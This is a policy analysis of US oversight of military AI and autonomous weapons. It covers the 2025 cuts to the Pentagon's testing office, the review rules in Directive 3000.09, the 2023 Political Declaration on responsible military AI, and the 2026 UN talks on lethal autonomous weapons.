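DOT&E is further removed, overseeing tests that others carry out. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests. Its staff approve test plans for programmes on an oversight list and report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and how the system performed. The Director can reject a test plan, but a critical report does not by itself stop DoD from fielding a weapon.

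The manual applies to AI systems that DoD acquires by any route, but DOT&E approves departures from it only for systems on the oversight list. For other systems, independent scrutiny depends mainly on the service's own testers.

### The 2025 cuts to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official gave Defense News a lower figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). By January 2026 the office had risen to 45 civilian posts, 64% fewer than the earlier 126.

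DoD's stated reason was efficiency. Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), refers to an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year and said the office would still carry out its legal duties. Anonymous sources quoted in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said DOT&E's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system, helped trigger the order.

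Hegseth made a broader case for speed in a speech that November, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The argument has some force, because soldiers are also at risk while they wait for a weapon. A drone detector that finds 80% of drones today might save more lives than one that finds 95% in three years. But a commander who uses the first detector needs to know that it misses one drone in five, which DoD learns through testing.

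A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when DoD stopped work on a support contract. According to Military Times, DOT&E also closed the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, which may make it harder to keep the AI manual up to date.

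The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The staff shrank by more than the list's 35%, so programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using DoD's faster "middle tier" route for buying weapons. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid some testing requirements. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

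In August 2026, members of the congressional armed services committees wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse the cuts. They called the reorganisation "costly and reckless" and asked for the analysis behind it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also cited a law passed after the cuts, which requires DoD to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties, and they argued that GAO's findings showed DoD was not complying.

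There is strong evidence that DOT&E has less capacity, but weaker evidence of harm. This is because GAO relied partly on the accounts of overworked staff, and it reported an increased risk without identifying a faulty weapon that had reached troops. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, since the concern is that nobody will document the faults.

GAO criticised DoD's test policies in December 2025, before it reviewed the cuts. It made 13 recommendations, including earlier involvement of testers and repeated rounds of testing, both of which would help with AI. DoD agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter, DoD had not yet addressed any of them.

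### DOT&E's latest annual report

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, rated testing as adequate for 16 of the 26 systems assessed, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, which was similar to previous years. One cause of inadequate testing was that DoD had fielded systems before operational tests. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the cuts, because two-thirds of the fiscal year had passed before Hegseth's order.

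DOT&E rejected one test plan and one test master plan during the year, in both cases because the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations. It found four of 11 systems (36%) operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, the difference could easily be due to chance.

DOT&E's annual report covers AI only briefly, with no main section on the subject and no overall figures for AI-enabled systems. DOT&E completed a separate report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. In the annual report's *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter, the office calls for more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also plans to study how recent cuts to the test workforce have affected expertise in emerging technology. DOT&E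 intends to overhaul its policies and manuals, so the 2024 rules on AI may change.

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. DoD called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires DOT&E to publish an unclassified report online. The files were still at their old addresses on 17 August, and POGO has posted its own links to them. The website's link to the current oversight list now requires a government access card, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether DOT&E is overseeing a particular AI system.

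## Senior review of autonomous weapons

Senior officials can block some autonomous weapons by refusing to approve them, a power that DOT&E's reports do not have. Under Directive 3000.09, three officials must check the plans for testing such a weapon and approve it before formal development. Before it enters service, three must check the testing itself and approve the weapon again.

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, had said in 2022 that the directive's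 "fundamental approach" was sound.

As Lawfare explains, the policy determines which weapons need an extra level of review. Neither version of the directive bans any type of weapon, but many people inside the department believed that the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, according to a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks.

### What counts as autonomous

DoD's definitions depend on who selects the target, not on whether the weapon uses AI:

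- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but a person can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that DoD intends to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still track targets, rank them and choose when to fire.

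A weapon with no machine learning can therefore be autonomous. Tan gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s.

A specific target group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of tanks, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. Suppose a drone circles over enemy territory looking for radars. If the operator picks one radar on a screen and the drone attacks it, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it loses its radio link on the way. If the operator tells it to attack any radar of a certain model within ten kilometres, it is autonomous.

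### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to approve each strike. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the type of radar, the search area and the time limit, without ever seeing the individual targets.

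Those choices can affect the risk as much as the quality of the software does. Suppose the drone mistakes one in 1,000 other objects for a radar. If it flies past 50 of them before it finds its target, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. If the commander confines it to an area with only five such objects, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Estimating this risk requires knowing roughly how many such objects the area contains and how often the drone makes mistakes, and the error rate has to come from testing.

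DoD's public statements have not always made this clear. In June 2026 an official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. People usually take "in the loop" to mean that a person selects each target. On that reading the statement is wrong, because the directive provides a way to approve weapons that select their own targets.

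### Which weapons need review

| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a base with people in it or a crewed vehicle against sudden or mass attacks | No, if it targets only equipment |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed drones or other uncrewed vehicles | No, if it targets only equipment |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force such as jamming | No, if it targets only equipment |
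| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A modified version of an approved weapon | Yes, if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially |

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines at all.

There is a practical case for the defensive exemptions. A ship's crew may have only seconds to react to a group of incoming missiles, which is too little time to approve each shot. Operators can also stop the exempt weapons, which fire at missiles and drones, not people.

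An exemption applies to a particular use of a weapon, so the ship's gun would need specific approval before a commander could use it autonomously against people. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises DoD's definitions because many weapons fit more than one of them, depending on the mode. The directive partly deals with this by treating a weapon that has both kinds of mode as autonomous.

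It is less clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked DoD to clarify this soon after the revision. The service or agency that wants the weapon has to submit it for review, and can ask the working group for advice if unsure. DoD's purchasing rules are also meant to require a written record when a weapon is exempt. But a service that wrongly classifies its own weapon as semi-autonomous could avoid the review without anyone senior noticing.

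### What the reviewers must verify

The review before development comes after early research and design, so engineers can build prototypes without it. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The term covers every purchasing route, including the "middle tier" programmes that mostly fall outside DOT&E's oversight.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
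|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and doctrine support it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
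| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards work, and someone is monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Correction | No separate check | Testers have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The working group, which includes representatives of DOT&E, the CDAO and DoD's General Counsel, advises the reviewers.

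The testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. Each weapon must go through verification (checking that engineers built it to its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need), followed by developmental and operational tests. Together these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

- works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures;
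- completes its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator for further input;
- is robust enough to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures.

DoD counts decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure. This fills a gap in its cybersecurity authorisations, which can omit a model's performance against disguised vehicles and leave it to be covered by the system's requirements.

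DoD uses "minimise" to mean reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reducing the risk as far as possible, which would mean never firing the weapon. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures and does not specify what level is acceptable.

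Testing continues after a weapon enters service, since changes made after initial operational testing require new tests to ensure that critical safety features still work. This makes quick corrections harder. Engineers might retrain the radar-hunting drone overnight to ignore a new decoy, but testers would still have to check that it stays within its geographical limits.

### How the ethical principles became review criteria

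The 2023 directive reproduces DoD's five ethical principles in full and requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them and with the 2022 Pathway. Before development, the reviewers must verify that plans exist to ensure this consistency. Before fielding, they must verify that the AI's deployment and use will be consistent with both.

DoD's general commitment to its AI principles thus became a condition of approval for AI-enabled weapons that need senior review. If testers found that a drone sometimes ignored a stop command, a reviewer could reject it under the "governable" principle. Rejecting a weapon for falling short of "appropriate" judgment would be harder, because the principles don't define "appropriate". DoD told the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Without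 such requirements, the three reviewers have to decide for themselves what counts as consistent with the principles.

### Is the review enforceable?

Directive 3000.09 does well on two parts of the four-part test of enforceability and less well on the others:

1. Named duty: strong. Each service must test its weapons and submit those that need review, and the directive names the officials who must verify the results.
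2. Measurable standard: weak. Terms such as "sufficient confidence" leave the pass mark to each programme and its reviewers.
3. Independent tester: partial. The services test their own weapons. DOT&E evaluates the results only for weapons under its oversight, and it has lost much of its staff.
4. Someone able to stop fielding: strong, unless DoD waives the review. All three officials must approve, so any one of them can block a weapon.

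The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four reviewing officials can request a waiver, so an official who failed to persuade a colleague during the review could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive it. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for a waiver or require a review afterwards.

A waiver removes the need for senior approval and the checks that go with it, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and obtain a legal review. Operators must still follow the law of war. The danger is that no senior official outside the service would have to confirm that the tests took place or that the results were good enough.

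Mark Gubrud (2015) criticised the waiver in the original directive and argued that the definitions gave semi-autonomous weapons a "green light". That phrase overstates what the 2023 text allows, since it requires testing for these weapons. But Gubrud's concern about classification still matters, because a weapon classed as semi-autonomous needs no approval from the three officials, even if it is designed to kill people.

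### How many weapons has DoD reviewed?

DoD does not appear to have published how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted by waiver. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review by 2019. An official declined to discuss individual weapons in January 2023, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) a similar answer that September.

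This silence is difficult to interpret because DoD might have built few weapons that needed review, kept the reviews secret or judged most weapons exempt. Tan found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct statement from DoD that it had not. DoD is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

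Congress should know more than the public does. Three defence authorization acts require DoD to report to it:

- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons.
- The act for 2025 requires a comprehensive report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The act for 2026 requires notice of any waiver.

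These laws make it harder for DoD to waive reviews without Congress finding out. They don't let the committees overturn a waiver, so a committee that objected would have to rely on hearings, funding or a new law.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, required DoD to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The deadline allowed a little over 60 working days for the update, compared with the 160 or more in DoD's standard timetable for a new rule.

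The order did not specify whether the review should become stricter or looser. The White House asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for consistency with a broader policy that calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops. Gallego warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases as a result. Horowitz was less worried about the update, telling NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons anyway. This is a reasonable point about weapons that might hit their own users, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that mainly harm civilians, which a unit may never discover.

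DoD does not appear to have published a new version of the 2023 text by early December 2026. On 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 text as current. DoD might have missed the deadline, or finished a text that it has not released.

### The case for changing the definitions

In July 2026 Tan argued that DoD should clarify its definitions but did not need to replace them. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected. If they are, the swarm can count as semi-autonomous and skip senior review; otherwise it needs approval. DoD could reduce the uncertainty by specifying how far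 and for how long a weapon may pursue a group that has broken up.

Another difficulty is that some weapons can do more than their users allow. Anduril, a defence company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A change in operating procedure could make such a weapon autonomous, with little or no new engineering.

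CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, recommending that the review also cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons. If a program chooses targets and sends each one to a drone that attacks only what it is told to, a reviewer who looks at the drone alone might miss that no person chose the target. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make a related change by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

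### The case for faster approval

An enemy can jam the radio links that remotely piloted drones depend on. Drones that can finish a mission alone are more useful, and a slow review delays their deployment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that DoD also wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027.

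CSIS argues that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now because Russia is learning from combat. Its evidence is inconsistent, since it says both that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems and that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. In any case, the directive leaves considerable room for such experiments because exercises do not count as fielding.

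The stronger argument is that suppliers can update models faster than DoD can review them. If testing and review take 90 days and a supplier retrains its model every 30 days, the version that DoD approves is already three versions old. Wood and Hamilton point out that a late review can also force engineers to redo every version built on a faulty one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review proceeds alongside development.

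This could save time without lowering the standard, because companies would find problems earlier. But the advisers would give input only at the companies' discretion, and someone independent would still have to judge the finished weapon. Wood and Hamilton oppose cutting legal review and doubt that less bureaucracy can solve the basic difficulty of testing machine learning quickly.

### The case for stricter human control

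*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that people should make the decision to kill in close ground combat. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos, an Army Ranger platoon leader, authorised soldiers to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The soldiers hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictory information, and that autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air. On a city street, however, a weapon may have to distinguish a child who is hiding from one who is planting a bomb.

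The example also shows that human judgment can fail, so it does not establish that a person would make fewer mistakes than a machine. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated targeting could reduce civilian casualties. Whether a person or a machine is more accurate will depend on the weapon and the conditions, and testing can help answer the question. Ramos's other point, that a commander should take responsibility for the decision, does not depend on error rates.

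Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Governments have debated international limits at the UN for more than a decade.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require weapons to let operators supervise them and stop an attack, and to keep records of how they selected targets. DoD would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to DoD. Neither bill had become law by the summer.

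The Senate version would prevent DoD from abolishing the review by rewriting its own directive. It would still require only that weapons be "sufficiently robust", without setting a figure. It would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons meet this standard, in a year when DoD's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

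## The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

Three weeks after DoD revised Directive 3000.09, the State Department invited other governments to adopt a similar approach to military AI. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Declaration lists good practices for all military AI, from payroll software to weapons. Governments can endorse it, but it has no legal force.

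The summit was the first in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. It also produced a separate "call to action" that 57 governments, including the United States and China, supported, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. The Declaration was an American document, and by October 2023 the State Department had not announced any endorsements. The department issued a revised text that November, and dozens of governments joined.

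### What changed between the two versions

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the 12 practices in the February text. The November text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces, has 10 measures. The practice on continuing to discuss the subject moved to a list of commitments at the end, and the one on nuclear weapons was removed.

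Under the February text, states were to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision about using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment at a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The State Department does not appear to have explained why it later dropped this statement. It may have done so because most of the countries it hoped would join have no nuclear weapons. The deletion did not change US policy. Fox News reports that Paul Dean, an arms control official, later said the United States would never leave such a decision to AI and invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

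Other changes were smaller:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Staff take appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Staff take appropriate care |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" AI with high-consequence uses | Omits "all", but oversight must be effective |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
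| Systems that keep learning | Monitor them to check critical safety features | Check those features by "processes such as monitoring" |
| Switching off | Build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Use appropriate safeguards, for example that ability |
| Training | Teach users what a system can and cannot do | Also reduce "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too readily |
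| Exports | Discuss how the practices apply to them | No mention |

The February and November versions have the same main sentence on testing, but the introduction changed. Under the February wording, quoted in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), states should apply the measures "across the life cycle". The November version changed this to "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle", which lets each government decide which stages are relevant.

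Most of the changes between the February and November versions gave governments more freedom. The change to the deactivation provision has the clearest effect on testing. Under the February wording, an AI-guided missile would have needed a way to deactivate it after launch, although DoD already has weapons that nobody can recall. Under the November wording, a government can choose a different safeguard, such as a limit on how far the missile flies, so testers may have no stop command to try.

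### How the measures follow DoD policy

Shawn Steene, a DoD adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the Declaration paragraph by paragraph and trace some of its measures to DoD documents. The origins of the other measures are fairly clear from their wording.

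| Measure | Closest earlier DoD source | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" principle | Engineers should also design the system for those uses |
| Testing and assurance across the life cycle | "Reliable" principle | Testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" |
| Checks on systems that keep learning | Directive 3000.09, on testing safety features after changes | Covers all military AI, but does not require a new test |
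| Auditable methods, data and documents | "Traceable" principle | Only "relevant defense personnel" need to be able to audit them |
| Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Directive 3000.09, on senior review | Covers more than weapons, but names no officials or stages |
| Ability to disengage or deactivate | "Governable" principle | An example of a safeguard, not a requirement |

The measures on uses and testing depend on each other. Nobody could design a test for an AI system whose purpose is "to help commanders", but testers can measure how well a model counts trucks in daylight drone video. Steene and Jenks add that testing should be more rigorous when a failure would have more serious consequences. The rule is sensible, but two governments could follow it and require very different error rates for the same system.

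A test result applies to only one version of a model, so systems that keep learning after deployment need repeated checks. The Declaration calls on states to ensure that critical safety features, such as a drone's stop command, have not degraded, but it does not specify how often to check.

The Declaration's measure on senior oversight covers more than the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Software that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, so the directive's review does not normally apply to it. Such software is almost certainly high-consequence, so a state that follows the Declaration should have senior officials oversee it. But each government decides which uses are "high-consequence" and which officials are senior enough.

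The commitment to consider threats from the start is much less prominent. None of the Declaration's ten measures explicitly calls for a threat analysis at the planning stage. Steene and Jenks link the measure on "appropriate care" to DoD's 2022 Pathway, which called for teams to consider AI risks "from the outset". A foreign official who read only the Declaration would probably not make that connection.

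### What endorsement involves

Governments that endorse the Declaration promise to implement its measures, announce their commitment, and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. They also agree to continue discussions and encourage other countries to join. Steene and Jenks stress that none of this adds to a state's obligations under international law.

The Declaration provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties. It also lacks all four parts of an enforceable testing requirement, because it assigns duties to "States" rather than a named official, sets no measurable standard, requires no independent tester, and gives no one the power to stop a system from entering service. Steene and Jenks explain that its measure on audits was never meant to open records to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment. If an endorsing government fielded an untested drone,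 other governments might criticise it, but only if they found out.

Endorsements grew quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. On 13 November, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined the United States, but that China had not. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the total at 47 later that month. By March 2024 it was 54, including the United States. The State Department listed 58 endorsing states by late November 2024.

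### The March 2024 meeting

On 19 and 20 March 2024 the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting of endorsing states, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Of the 60 governments, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. They set up three working groups, which Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes:

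- Assurance, led by the United States and Bahrain, took the measures on well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure.
- Accountability, led by Canada and Portugal, took training, documentation and appropriate care.
- Oversight, led by Austria, took legal reviews, senior oversight and unintended bias.

The United States chose assurance because its officials thought they had the most to offer there. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior DoD official, wanted to show that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". DoD supplied much of the agenda, and the chief architect of its Responsible AI Toolkit showed delegates the toolkit's website. He later said allies had responded very positively and wanted to turn the principles into benchmarks and tests.

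There is no clear public evidence that any government has changed how it tests AI because of the Declaration. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* advertises a UN side event on how endorsing states were putting the Declaration's measures into practice. It mentions exchanges between experts and help for countries with less experience. These could improve testing, but they are not evidence that testing has improved.

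The Declaration's effect would be hard to isolate. In 2021, NATO adopted principles very similar to DoD's, and Britain, France and Australia had also published their own policies before the Declaration. If one of these countries introduced a new testing rule, it might well have done so without the Declaration. A new rule in a country that had no such policy before joining would be stronger evidence of an effect.

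### Voluntary norms or a treaty?

Supporters argue that voluntary norms can achieve something now, while a treaty might take many years. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Decisions there require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The Declaration avoided this problem because the United States could publish a text and let willing governments join.

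The governments that endorsed the Declaration include several that are building military AI, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) accepts that the Declaration is neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, but calls it a "blueprint for a growing consensus". Officials also saw value in private talks, where governments might be more willing to discuss a failed test without activists and journalists present.

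In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that wants a treaty, ranked the Declaration among the weakest proposals any state had made in the UN discussions. The group objected that the text doesn't prohibit any weapons, even those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. It also called the Declaration a step back for the United States, which had already co-sponsored a UN proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

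The first objection is correct. The second is weaker, because the United States did not abandon the UN proposal. In May 2023, three months after the Hague summit, the United States and six other countries submitted draft articles that included a section on prohibited weapons. But *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* explains that these articles were meant to clarify existing law. They would have done little for campaigners who wanted new limits.

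The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, calling the Declaration a positive signal but an inadequate response to the dangers. Another concern is that the Declaration divides governments' attention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General, which noted the view that initiatives outside the UN could undermine more inclusive ones. Austria's record suggests that a government can support both kinds of initiative. It led one of the Declaration's working groups while sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and pressing for negotiations on new rules.

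Critics also had reason to say that the United States was exporting its own policy. Mortelmans denied that it was imposing US standards and said other countries, notably Ukraine, had expertise to share. One advantage of the similarity to US policy is that DoD already had offices and procedures for most of the measures, but this also meant that the United States had to change very little to endorse the Declaration.

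A treaty would not necessarily improve testing. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside which version of a model a drone is running or how often it makes mistakes. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out most military AI, such as software that analyses intelligence. A treaty's main advantage over the Declaration is that it would be harder to abandon. A new government can legally ignore its predecessor's political promise, but a state that has joined a treaty must follow it or formally withdraw.

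### US policy since the Declaration

At the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The US position had changed by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, says that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and that the United States and China did not. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 endorsing countries, still without either of them.

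The A Coruña text is also voluntary, but it gives more detail on testing than the 2023 Declaration. REAIM (2026) invites governments to:

- apply principles of responsible use from the earliest planning stages until they retire a system;
- write testing requirements into their policies, military doctrine and purchasing procedures;
- match each system to the specific uses for which someone has tested it;
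- protect data against poisoning and other manipulation;
- keep audit trails and report incidents throughout the life cycle.

All of these ideas have counterparts in US policy, so DoD's existing rules do not explain why the United States declined to sign. Delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Of the five countries that led the Declaration's working groups, Austria, Canada and Portugal endorsed the A Coruña text, while the United States and Bahrain did not.

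The United States had already changed how it voted at the UN. In December 2025 it opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons that passed by 164 votes to 6, although it had supported a similar one a year earlier. It also opposed a resolution that arranged three days of informal talks on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration was probably one reason for the shift on autonomous weapons, along with wider geopolitical tensions and the resolution's wording.

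It is unclear whether the United States still convenes the Declaration's endorsers. They planned a second plenary for 2025, but there appears to be no public record that it took place. In the summer of 2025 the State Department merged the arms control bureau that had run the project into a new one. DiNanno (2026), who oversees the department's arms control work, told the Senate in March 2026 that the wider reorganisation had strengthened its work on international security. The merger did not cancel the Declaration, and the United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but the endorsers seem to have lost their main organiser.

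*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats the informal UN talks as a new forum for governments to agree on norms for military AI. But it also describes a "patchwork" of existing initiatives and a reluctance among the great powers to help set joint norms.

### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the countries in the CCW agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the chair as saying that 128 states had agreed to draft it over the next two years. They did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

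The agreement to hold more talks was a compromise. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners said it delayed a decision by two more years.

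The drafters can build on a "rolling text" that a group of government experts has been working on since 2024 and that its chair revises after each round of discussion. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70. The draft covers accountability, as well as prohibitions and other limits on autonomous weapons. It also has a section on measures to help states comply with the law of war. These measures could include a duty to test.

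One disputed phrase in the draft is "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan argued that the law of war already requires this. The United States called it useful guidance on following the law, but not a legal requirement in itself. If the US view prevails, the phrase will have much the same status as "appropriate" judgment has in DoD's own policies.

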